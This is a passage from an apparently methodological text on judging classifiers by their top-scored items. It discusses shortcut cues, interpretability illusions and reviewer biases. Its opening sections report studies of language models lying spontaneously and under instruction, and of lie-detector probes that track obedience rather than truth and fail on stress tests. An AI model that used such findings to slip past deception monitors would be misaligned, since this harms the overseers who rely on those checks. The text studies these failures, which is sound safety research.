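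Models rarely respond deceptively in these scenarios without encouragement, so the researchers usually added an instruction such as "Please be deceptive in your response." A model with 8 billion parameters gave 271 of its 2,979 deceptive test responses without such an instruction, and one with 70 billion gave 122 of its 2,928.

Across all the lies, the detector had an AUROC of 0.94 for the smaller model and 0.98 for the larger. When the researchers compared each lie with the truthful response to the same scenario, instructed lies scored higher in 90% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and how they had trained the detector. Spontaneous lies scored higher in only 53% to 72% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. At the threshold in use, the detector flagged 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's.

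The overall AUROC could hardly have revealed poor performance on spontaneous lies. If a detector ranked every instructed lie from the larger model perfectly but did no better than chance on the 122 spontaneous ones, its overall AUROC would still be 0.98. A review of the top-scored responses wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because the reviewer would see only two or three spontaneous lies (two per cent of 122) among a great many correctly flagged instructed ones.

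One explanation for the gap is that the detector learned how a model behaves when told to lie, which is only part of what people mean by deception. Some of the smaller model's lies read like bad acting, with stage directions such as a nervous smile. Its lies were also shorter than its truthful responses, averaging 222 tokens (words or parts of words) against 274. The detector could use either feature as a cue. But the gap also appeared with a detector trained on lies written by people and other models, so the smaller model's acting can't fully explain it.

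The researchers prefer a more cautious reading because the spontaneous lies are subtle. Many mislead by omission or euphemism, and some disclose the awkward fact almost as plainly as the truthful response does. In one scenario, a religious leader asks whether his donation shipments are safe. Both responses admit that explosives passed through the system undetected, and the detector gives them nearly identical scores. One could reasonably doubt whether the response classed as a lie is one.

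Other work suggests that subtlety isn't the only reason. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), probes trained on spontaneous deception also worked very well on instructed deception, but probes trained on instructed deception did worse on spontaneous deception than probes trained on spontaneous deception itself. If spontaneous lies were too faint to detect, training on them shouldn't have helped so much. The scenarios are different, however, so this doesn't settle how many of the lies missed in the first study were detectable.

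### From a suspected cue to a tested one

A pattern in 100 messages may be a coincidence. Reviewers can check it in several ways, and a cue that passes more than one check is much more credible.

The easiest check is to compare how often the cue occurs at the top with how often it occurs among known positives. Suppose 57 of the 95 real cases in the top 100 (60%) contain a crisis-line number, but only 10 of 200 suicidal messages that users reported themselves (5%) do. If crisis-line numbers had no connection with the score, about five of the 95 would be expected to contain one. The known positives have to be collected without using the classifier, or they may overrepresent the same cues. Comparing the top with all messages would be a mistake, because any working classifier will have a higher proportion of messages about suicide at the top than in the collection as a whole.

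Software can sometimes find such differences before a person suspects them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the pneumothorax images by the classifier's internal features and picked out a group with many errors and a group with few. Drains were present in 17% of the images in the high-error group and 84% in the low-error group. The same method failed to separate the subgroups of interest in a collection of bone and joint X-rays, so finding no difference with it is weak evidence that none exists.

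A difference in frequency still doesn't prove that the cue raises the score. People who quote a helpline number may also write longer messages, and the classifier may respond to length. The reviewer should next add or remove the cue and score the message again. In the small example, deleting the number from the charity's notice lowers its score from 0.73 to 0.12, and adding it to the quiet disclosure raises that message's score from 0.12 to 0.73. She should also try a control edit, such as replacing the crisis line with a plumber's number, in case any phone number has the same effect. Near the top of the list, she should compare totals instead of scores, because removing a cue worth 3 points from a message with a total of 10 lowers the score only from 0.99995 to 0.9991, which is easy to mistake for no effect.

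Editing works better for text than for X-rays, where erasing a drain may leave traces that the classifier has never seen. Researchers can instead control the cue when they choose the training data. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses training sets in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases contain a drain. Because the researchers set the strength of this association, they know what shortcut they are trying to remove.

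Another check is to measure performance on items without the cue, as both X-ray studies with large gaps did. This is closest to what a user of the classifier needs to know, but items without the cue may also be harder for other reasons, such as if pneumothoraces without drains are smaller. Li and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing images with and without tubes only among the smallest pneumothoraces.

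Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues took this kind of testing furthest in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026). They suspected that lie detectors respond to whether an answer follows instructions, which is close to the guess about the Boeing example. Models are normally instructed to be honest, so in ordinary data a true answer also follows instructions. The researchers therefore wrote questions in which a true answer can break the instructions. In one, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, appears in round brackets and a wrong answer, 11, in square ones. A detector that responds to truth should rate 13 as the more truthful answer.

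The researchers tested eight published probes, one of them in two versions. Eight of the nine detectors had an AUROC between 0.03 and 0.39, so they mostly scored the obedient wrong answer higher. The ninth reached 0.956, but it ranked answers backwards on two of the study's four other tests, so its result here probably isn't good evidence that it works. The researchers also tested whether probes respond to how likely an answer is, or to what a character in the prompt believes. Several probes failed these tests too, though others passed.

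In a second experiment with more natural material, models answered factual questions once as a helpful assistant and once in a role such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if it suited the role. Most probes separated the true answers from the false ones well. But only the false answers followed a role-play prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. One probe reads the model's activations after the model is asked whether it has just lied. Its score fell from 0.901 to 0.328 when the researchers placed both answers after the same role-play prompt.

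The results of the two experiments don't always agree. A probe trained on DolusChat, the dataset that Hollinsworth and colleagues used for their main detector, had the worst result on the bracket questions, at 0.032. Yet its score barely changed in the role-play experiment, going from 0.906 to 0.901. A cue can mislead a classifier on questions designed to exploit it without doing much damage on other material. Measuring how much the cue matters in practice requires testing the classifier on the kind of items it will score.

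Once researchers have identified a cue, they can try to remove it. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on simple facts and added examples in which the model is instructed to answer incorrectly. In those examples, obeying the instruction means giving a false answer, so the probe can't treat obedience and truth as the same thing. It got a perfect AUROC on all three tests of suspected cues, which is unsurprising because the researchers had designed its training with those cues in mind. Its AUROC of 0.976 in the role-play experiment with matched prompts is more impressive because its training data contained no such roles.

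A classifier can still rely on cues that researchers didn't think to remove. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on asking the model whether it lied passed all three tests almost perfectly, but its AUROC was 0.171 in the role-play experiment with matched prompts. It presumably responds to another cue that the researchers have not yet identified.

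## Why a clear pattern among the top items can be misleading

After reading the 100 highest-scored messages, a reviewer can usually describe in a few words what the classifier seems to detect. Suppose 90 of the 100 are farewells. She might reason as follows:

1. The highest-scored messages share a property, since nearly all of them are farewells.
2. Therefore, the classifier detects farewells.
3. Therefore, it will also detect farewells in other data, such as another service's messages.

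The first statement is an observation, although another reader might not see the same pattern. The second doesn't follow from it. If the classifier detects farewells, farewells should usually score higher than otherwise similar messages. But she has read only the messages that scored highest, and there may be thousands of farewells with low scores. The classifier may instead be responding to message length, as with the crisis-line numbers. In that case the third statement will be false for a service where people say goodbye in five words.

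She could test the second statement by editing messages and rescoring them, but she may not bother if the pattern looks obvious. Several experiments suggest that an obvious pattern is weak evidence.

### Reading the top inputs of a neuron

The best evidence comes from interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. Researchers often choose a single neuron or a direction (a weighted sum of many neurons), run a large collection of texts or images through the network, and examine the inputs that activate that neuron or direction most.

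This is very close to reviewing a classifier's top-scored items, with the unit's activation in place of the score. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) counts anything that assigns a number to each input as a unit, and its tests include the outputs of classifiers and probes. The deception probes discussed earlier are directions in a language model's activations.

The main difference is that someone trained the classifier to find a particular thing, whereas nobody chose what a neuron should respond to. If one message in 1,000 is suicidal and 95 of the top 100 are, luck can't explain the result, and the reviewer has good reason to think the classifier finds suicidal messages in this data. The research on neurons is more relevant to the other patterns she notices, such as farewells or crisis-line numbers, which nobody trained the classifier to find.

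### One neuron with three meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, an early language model from Google. The sentences came from questions on the website Quora, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each randomly chosen neuron in the final layer, they read the ten sentences from each of these four collections that activated it most.

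Among the Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. Among the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with a date and described a historical event, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, they described people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. The model was the same each time, and someone who had read only the Quora questions could easily have concluded that the neuron detects song titles. Neuron 221 isn't unusual, since the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

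They also measured how readily people find patterns. Two annotators read each set of ten sentences. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron. Others contained the top sentences for a random direction, which weights the neurons at random, so there is no reason to expect it to mean anything. The rest contained sentences drawn at random. Annotators knew which collection the sentences came from but not whether they were top-activating or drawn at random.

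| Sentences in the set | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Annotators therefore found patterns about as often for random directions as for real neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, points out that the paper gives no confidence intervals. The Wilson intervals are about 61% to 91% for neurons, 66% to 91% for random directions and 5% to 31% for random sentences. The samples are too small to rule out a moderate difference between neurons and random directions, but both rates are clearly higher than the rate for random sentences.

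Often only one person reviews the top-scored messages, so the results for individual annotators also matter. On average, each annotator found a pattern in about a third of the random sets. An accidental pattern is less likely to cover most of 100 messages than most of ten, but a reviewer who bases a theory on a handful of striking examples is in much the same position as those annotators.

The researchers give three explanations, the first of which concerns the data. BERT represents each sentence as a point in a space with 768 dimensions, one for each neuron in the layer. The four collections occupy such different regions of this space that a simple classifier can usually identify which collection a sentence came from. The sentences furthest along a given direction therefore come from a different region in each collection.

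This explains why the pattern changes. A pattern appears at all partly because BERT places similar sentences close together. The ten furthest points in any direction are often neighbours, so they tend to share a topic or style even if the direction has no meaning. Unusual sentences also contribute, since the most distant 1% of the Quora questions account for 48% of the top activations, but removing them did not eliminate the illusion.

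The third explanation is annotator error. Annotators differed in how many patterns they saw, from an average of 0.56 per set for one to 1.6 for another.

Something similar could happen with a classifier for suicidal messages, since most modern classifiers also represent similar messages in similar ways. The top 100 messages might mostly mention exams on a service for students and firearms on a service for veterans. A reviewer who saw only the students' messages could conclude that the classifier detects exam stress.

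### Clear descriptions of untrained networks

Language models now do much of the reading in interpretability research, and they have a related problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) studies sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break another network's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A language model reads the examples that activate a feature most and writes a description of the feature. It then uses the description to predict which words in a set of test examples activate the feature, and the accuracy of these predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

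The researchers computed these scores for language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and for copies of the same models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest models. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so that even repeated words had different inputs. The scores then fell almost to chance.

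In the random networks, most features responded to one particular word or a few words, while in the trained networks, features became less tied to single words in later layers. The interpretability score didn't reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't show that sparse autoencoders have found something of value in a trained model, not that the autoencoders find nothing of value.

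Unlike the description of BERT's neuron 221, which failed on other text, "responds to the word *watermelon*" may accurately describe a feature in a random network. The mistake would be to conclude that the network learned the feature in training. Similarly, if every message in the top 100 contains the word "suicide", the reviewer has learned little about how sophisticated the classifier is, because a program that counts the word would produce a similar list.

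In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the autoencoder but not the language model. When they forced each feature's direction to stay near its random starting point, which still allowed a fair amount of learning, the average interpretability score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. In a stricter version, in which random weights determined which texts activate each feature, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. The score can therefore detect some kinds of randomness. The researchers present their result as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

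### Pets or animals

A description can fit every top item and still be too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng illustrate this with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary neuron activates on the dogs and the cat, so the correct description is "pet". "Animal" also fits those three pictures, but it is too broad because it fits the other three as well.

| Description | Share of activating pictures that fit it | Share of pictures fitting it that activate the neuron |
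|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% |
| Cat | 33% | 100% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 100% | 50% |

Someone who looks only at the activating pictures can calculate the middle column but not the last one. "Pet" and "animal" both get 100%, and only the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which are animals but don't activate, show that "animal" is wrong. In the same way, if the top 100 is full of suicidal messages, "messages about death" fits it just as well as "messages from people who intend to die".

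Oikarinen and colleagues' names for the middle column (recall) and the last column (precision) are the reverse of those used in a review of a classifier's top-scored items. They treat the description as the prediction and the neuron's activation as the truth, whereas in a top-scored review the classifier makes the prediction and the reader's judgement is the truth. Their recall, the share of highly activating inputs that show the concept, therefore corresponds to precision at k.

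A description can also be too narrow. If a unit responds to several things, whichever fills the top ranks will determine the description, as *Circuit Insights* (2025) found for features of a language model. A classifier might respond to both farewells and requests for pills, but a reviewer will notice only the farewells if they score slightly higher.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned these two errors into tests of the measures researchers use to grade descriptions. They started with a correct description and a list of the inputs that fit it. In the missing labels test, they removed a random half of the list, which makes the description too narrow. In the extra labels test, they doubled the list by adding random inputs, which makes the description too broad. A good measure should give a lower grade in both cases.

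Only five of the 18 measures passed, among them F1 and the correlation between the unit's activation and the presence of the concept. The share of top inputs that fit the description almost always fell in the missing labels test but never in the extra labels test. Most failures involved rare concepts. For concepts present in more than 10% of inputs, every measure except the share of top inputs could detect the extra labels, but suicidal messages are far rarer than that.

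Adding a few random items to the top ones may not solve the problem. When the researchers used 25 top inputs and 25 random ones, the correlation failed the extra labels test, which it had passed when they used all the inputs. If 1% of messages mention death, a random sample of 25 has only about a 22% chance of including even one of them, so the reviewer probably won't see a message about death that scored low.

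### Readers who explain a classifier's errors

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the patterns people see in a group of items are correct. The study looked at errors rather than top scores. It used slice discovery algorithms, which search a classifier's results for groups of similar items on which it often fails. A person then reads each group and describes the kind of item the classifier has trouble with.

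The classifier in the study recognised objects in everyday photographs. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of 20 photographs and wrote a hypothesis about each group, for example that the classifier often misses broccoli on pizza. Two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, had produced two-thirds of the groups, and the rest were random selections of errors. The students didn't know which groups were random.

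The researchers then looked for photographs that matched each of the 180 hypotheses. They could test 136 hypotheses, for which they found at least 15 photographs each. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the classifier's accuracy on the matching photographs was more than 20 percentage points lower than on photographs of the same object in general. By this standard, 51% of the hypotheses were correct.

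A hypothesis that fitted most of the group was no more likely to be right. For the two algorithms' groups, 61% of all the hypotheses were correct, compared with 60% of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs. The sample was too small to rule out a weak relationship, but a strong one would probably have shown up. Three students read each group, and they often disagreed. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' groups, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%.

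The researchers explain that this happens because the algorithms search for errors. Suppose an algorithm shows a reader 20 photographs of giraffes standing next to zebras, and the classifier missed the giraffe in most of them. The classifier may have found the giraffe in hundreds of similar photographs that the algorithm didn't show her because it was searching for errors. A review of top-scored items selects by score instead of by error, but the effect is similar because the reader never sees the farewells that scored low.

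The students in the study had no special knowledge of the subject, so a clinician reading messages about suicide might do better than they did. The measured accuracies are approximate because the researchers used another model to find candidate photographs, though the main findings held when they varied the method.

### What a pattern is still worth

The top-scored sentences in these studies did have something in common. In the BERT experiment, both annotators found a pattern in about 80% of the top sets but only 14% of the random sets. When they found one, it covered an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences in the neurons' top sets, compared with 5.05 in the random sets. But the average for the top sets of random directions was 6.89, so the patterns are better evidence of how BERT arranges sentences than of what a particular neuron does.

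Some directions keep their meaning across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether each of 915 common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation increased. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs showed such a trend, compared with about 1.7% expected by chance. Only about 1.6% of pairs showed the same trend in all four collections. That is still far more than chance would produce across all four, but most trends found in one collection didn't hold in all the others.

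One of the tools in the slice-discovery study also helped. Students' hypotheses were correct for 73% of Domino's groups, compared with 35% of the random selections of errors. The figure for PlaneSpot was 49%, which was not significantly better than random. Choosing and grouping items well can therefore double the share of correct hypotheses, although more than a quarter were still wrong with Domino.

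This supports using the top items to form hypotheses and then testing them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, take this view of examples in general. They warn that looking at examples can work like a Rorschach test, in which people see what they already believe, and suggest that "skepticism should be proportional to the feeling of intuitiveness".

### Testing a pattern before relying on it

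Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking a pattern on more than one dataset. For the reviewer, this means writing down her description before looking at messages from a second service. Reading the second service's top 100 isn't enough, since it may contain no farewells simply because few people there write them. The neuron 221 example has the same problem, as Wikipedia probably contains few questions about song lyrics. She should find farewells on the second service without using the classifier and check whether they score higher than similar messages that aren't farewells.

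The choice of dataset also matters. *Position* (2026), a paper on the science of AI, argues that an explanation should also predict what happens when competing shortcuts no longer occur together with the suspected mechanism. If farewells on the first service tend to be long, the classifier may be responding to length, so a service with short farewells would be much more informative than one where they are equally long.

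She also needs to know what patterns she would have found anyway. If the classifier is a probe, she can replace its weights with random ones and read the new top items. On the full million messages, the classifier would pass this test too easily, because a random direction would rarely put many suicidal messages at the top. She would do better to rank only messages already known to be suicidal, once with the classifier and several times with random directions. If the random rankings also have farewells at the top, or other themes that are just as striking, she has learned little about the classifier. Someone else should mix up the order of the lists so that she doesn't know which one came from the classifier.

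For other classifiers, an engineer can train a second copy on the same data with the labels shuffled. According to Leavitt and Morcos, researchers have used this control to test methods that highlight the important parts of an image. Many of these methods produced nearly identical pictures for the properly trained model and the one trained on shuffled labels.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a broader case for such baselines. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many regions without correcting for their number. A reviewer who looks for any pattern has the same problem. If she considers 50 unrelated properties and each has a 5% chance of looking unusually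 common by luck, the chance that at least one will is 92%. Correcting for the number of properties deals with luck, but according to the paper, some false findings are well above chance and disappear only when compared with results from a randomised network.

The most direct test is to look for counterexamples, here farewells with low scores. Suppose a search for common phrases finds 5,000 farewells, including the 90 in the top 100. If most of the other 4,910 score below 0.1, a farewell alone isn't enough for a high score. If most score above 0.5 while ordinary messages score near zero, the description has passed a serious test. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should show people such counter-evidence, since most existing tools look for items that resemble the examples a person already has. One of their participants asked for other images to check a hypothesis against.

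Searching for phrases doesn't work for properties such as a resigned tone, and finding examples by reading random messages takes a long time. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used an inexpensive model to predict which images showed a concept. They sampled those images, and images that strongly activated the neuron, more often than others, then corrected for the uneven sampling. This needed about one-thirtieth as many human labels as uniform sampling to reach the same accuracy.

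Another option is to write new examples. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write ten texts similar to those that activated a feature. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 responded to no more than half of the new texts, and 23 to no more than a fifth. Poor writing doesn't explain most of the failures. People who didn't know where the texts came from looked at a sample of the new texts that didn't activate the feature, and judged 79% of them indistinguishable from the feature's original examples, compared with 83% for real examples.

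About 94% of these features responded to more than half of the texts, which is encouraging, but the researchers had excluded roughly four-fifths of the features they sampled, including those that were rarely active, and the excluded features may be less reliable. A reviewer could test her own description in the same way by asking someone to write 50 farewells like those in the top 100, then scoring them with the classifier. If many score low, she should check that they read like real messages before she rejects the description.

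## How reviewers come to confirm what they expect

A reviewer who opens the 100 messages that a classifier scored highest for suicidal content already knows that they all scored high. Four effects can then distort her count of suicidal messages. She may read only messages she expects to be suicidal. Seeing a message's score may pull her judgement toward that score. She may trust the classifier enough to check less carefully. And her idea of what counts as suicidal may shift with the share of suicidal messages among those she has just read.

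These effects have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another. For example, hiding the scores doesn't change which messages the reviewer reads.

### Testing where the answer should be yes

*On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task* (Wason, 1960) reports the classic experiment on the first effect. Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They proposed other sets of three numbers, he told them whether each set fitted, and they announced the rule once they felt sure. Someone who suspected "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and hear yes both times. But the rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six people announced the correct rule without first announcing a wrong one.

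In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) define a positive test as examining a case that should have the property if the hypothesis is true. Trying 20, 22, 24 is a positive test of "even numbers going up by two", while trying 1, 2, 3 is a negative test. They argue that positive testing isn't the same as seeking confirmation, because a positive test can fail. If Wason's rule had been "even numbers below 15", then 20, 22, 24 would have refuted the guess. Wason's participants had trouble because their guesses often covered only sequences that also fit the true rule, so no positive test could refute them.

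A top-scored review is a positive test of the hypothesis that high-scored messages are suicidal and the rest aren't, because the reviewer reads only messages that the hypothesis predicts are suicidal. When the target is rare, this can be a very efficient way to find errors. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 of the million messages, 1,000 messages are suicidal, and 900 are both. Then 100 of the 1,000 flagged messages are false alarms and 100 of the 999,000 others are missed cases, so a random flagged message has a 10% chance of exposing an error, compared with 0.01% for a random unflagged one. Klayman and Ha show that positive tests generally have this advantage when the hypothesis and the target cover about equally many cases and both are rare.

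The advantage disappears if the flagged messages all lie inside the target. Suppose the classifier flags only 100 outright statements of wanting to die, all of them real, and misses 900 other suicidal messages. The reviewer gets a yes every time, like the person trying 20, 22, 24. Reading more of the flagged messages, or reading them more carefully, won't reveal the 900 that were missed. She could start from messages already known to be suicidal, such as ones that users reported themselves, and look up their scores, which can expose missed cases. Klayman and Ha treat this as a positive test too, but one that starts from the target instead of the hypothesis.

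So reviewing the top-scored items can reveal false alarms, as long as the reviewer can recognise them. The other three effects can make them harder to recognise.

### When the reader can see the verdict

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a value one has just seen. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 for people who saw 10 and 45 for people who saw 65, although the number on the wheel had nothing to do with the question. Reviewers have much better reason to be influenced by a classifier's score, so its influence is harder to notice.

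Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this pull in people labelling text. They hired 410 crowdworkers to label excerpts from recorded community conversations. The main experiment used 200 excerpts in which New Yorkers talked about health and vaccination during the pandemic. Five people labelled each excerpt, choosing from 20 labels, such as whether the speaker mentioned family and friends as a factor in a health decision. One group worked without suggestions. Three other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, each in a different format: as plain text, as text that disclosed the AI source, or already highlighted in the form.

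The table gives the share of GPT-4's suggested labels that the annotators also applied.

| Annotators who applied the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

The 38% figure comes from the group that saw highlighted labels. These annotators could remove any label they disagreed with, but the share that all five accepted was almost five times as high as without suggestions.

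The researchers then graded GPT-4 against the annotators' majority labels. Its average F1 was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text, although its answers were identical in both cases. The two sets of labels would also lead to different conclusions about the speakers. Unaided annotators found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while annotators with suggestions found 19.

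Inattention is probably not the main explanation, since people failed simple comprehension checks about equally often with and without suggestions. Some of the change may even be an improvement, because someone working through 20 boxes can easily overlook one that applies. The experiment can't show how much, because its only reference labels were the annotators' own. The task was also deliberately ambiguous and the annotators weren't experts, so suggestions might influence clinicians reading explicit messages less.

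### Relying on the machine

A number from a spun wheel can anchor people's estimates even when they don't trust it. In over-reliance on automation, by contrast, people accept a machine's output with too little checking because they trust it or because checking takes effort.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied both reasons in an experiment with 2,784 people. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared these figures themselves and knew which were wrong. They randomly varied whether participants had to correct the figures they rejected, whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, and whether the most accurate tenth of participants would earn a bonus.

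When rejecting a suggested figure meant extra work, people rejected fewer. They accepted more wrong figures but also overturned fewer right ones, so their accuracy was 68% with the extra work and 66% without it, with no difference in a regression that controlled for other factors. This balance depends on the mix of right and wrong items. Four of the seven suggested figures that counted toward the result were wrong. If 95 of 100 flagged messages are real cases, a reviewer who accepts everything is 95% accurate but finds none of the five false alarms.

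A review form could also push reviewers toward confirming the classifier's result if it asks for a written reason only when they mark an item as a false alarm. One remedy is to ask for a reason either way. Beck and colleagues propose having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones.

The bonus made no clear difference. Neither did the first three suggestions, which suggests that a few early successes don't determine how much people trust a system. Attitudes mattered more among the roughly 1,230 participants who had answered a survey on AI and automation a week earlier. Those with a more favourable view accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people may explain the difference. Still, they point out that AI researchers, who probably like AI more than most people do,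 may overlook errors when they evaluate AI systems. Having only the classifier's developers read its top-scored messages would therefore be unwise.

The kind of error also made a large difference. People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits but only 31% of those they had to check against the written rules about which emissions count. Everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so we can't tell whether people would have done better without them.

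An older study from Glasgow did compare review with and without predictions, and the predictions helped. Before the British government can release old documents, someone must check them for sensitive content, such as personal information or remarks that could damage relations with another country. In *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review*, McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis recruited eight people with a background in politics or international relations. Each read 60 real documents: 20 without predictions, 20 with predictions from a simulated classifier of moderate accuracy, and 20 with predictions that always matched an expert's judgement. Five documents in each batch were sensitive.

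| Predictions shown | Sensitive documents identified | Other documents identified | Balanced accuracy | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 68% | 0.50 | 151 |
| Moderately accurate | 58% | 80% | 0.69 | 260 |
| Always correct | 85% | 77% | 0.80 | 244 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the two shares, and tossing a coin would give 0.50. The reviewers were therefore no better than chance on their own, and the predictions made them faster and more accurate. They had to highlight the sensitive passages, and they rejected some predictions even when every prediction was correct, so they weren't simply copying. They also didn't agree with the predictions significantly more often when the screen showed higher confidence, though with eight people only a large effect would probably have shown up.

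This is good evidence that a classifier can help people who find a task harder than the classifier does. But suggestions that improve decisions about individual documents can also make readers less useful as an independent check on the classifier. The moderately accurate classifier had a balanced accuracy of 0.70, and people who saw its predictions reached 0.69. If their judgements had then served as reference labels for grading the same classifier, those labels would have contained some of its mistakes.

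### A standard that moves with the mix

Even a reader who never sees a score can change her standard as she reads. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, showed people a long series of dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each one was blue. The mix of colours stayed the same for some participants. Others saw fewer blue dots over time and began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. People also broadened what they counted as a threatening face or an unethical research proposal when these became rare. Neither warning people about the effect nor paying them to be consistent prevented it. When blue dots became more common instead, people became stricter about what they called blue.

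If this applies to suicidal messages, it would bias a top-scored review in the opposite direction from anchoring. Among dozens of explicit plans, a vague remark about not wanting to wake up may look mild, and the reviewer may mark it as a false alarm. Further down the list, where most messages are harmless, she may count the same remark as a real case. If she reads in score order, she would then understate precision at the top and overstate it lower down, and the classifier's scores would look less informative than they are.

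The experiments with dots used many more trials and a target with no written definition, so the effect may not be large over 100 messages. But the result suggests that telling reviewers to be consistent won't be enough. Shuffling the messages is a better safeguard because it keeps the mix roughly the same from start to finish.

### What agreement between readers can show

To make a review more credible, teams often have two people read the same items and report how well they agree. The percentage of agreement can mislead, because two readers who nearly always say yes will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

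kappa = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the readers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each gave the same number of yes answers as before but at random. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two readers.

Suppose two people read the top 100 messages. Each marks 95 as real cases, and they agree on 92 real cases and two false alarms, so their agreement is 94%. By chance they would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%, so kappa is only (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.37. When almost every item is positive, a few disagreements are enough to give a low kappa, so the low value doesn't necessarily mean that they read carelessly.

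A high kappa can also mislead. If both readers saw the classifier's verdicts and copied all of them, kappa would be 1, however bad the classifier was. Schroeder et al. and Beck et al. both warn that agreement can overstate quality when annotators have seen the same suggestions.

The best evidence that expectations do not strongly sway reviewers comes from *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of hateful posts that combine a picture and a caption. Graduate students labelled such posts with hints from language models, then labelled 500 new posts without hints. Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.59 with hints and 0.57 without, and the researchers conclude that the hints had a negligible effect.

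The result is some evidence that the hints didn't pull everyone strongly toward the same answer, since one would expect that to produce a bigger difference. It also helps that the hints were fairly weak. They gave a label and an explanation for the caption alone and for the picture alone, while the students had to judge the two together. But kappa measures how closely the students agreed with one another, and it can stay the same even if all their answers move toward the model's.

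| | Both say hateful | Only one does | Neither does | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without hints | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0.58 |
| With hints | 50 | 20 | 30 | 0.58 |

If the 20 disagreements are evenly split, each person calls 40 posts hateful without hints and 60 with them, but kappa stays the same. To detect such a shift, the researchers would have to give the same or randomly assigned posts to people with and without hints and compare how often each group's labels match the model's. Schroeder and colleagues made this comparison, so their result is more informative on the question.

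Sun and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.94 in both conditions after filtering. The filter removed posts that had no majority label or whose majority label differed from the intended one, which would raise agreement whether or not the hints influenced the labels.

Reviewers can also make the same errors without seeing a model's predictions. In the Glasgow study, the reviewers who saw no predictions had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.41, so they agreed with one another far more than chance would explain. Yet their balanced accuracy against the experts' judgements was 0.50.

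### Re-examining only the disagreements

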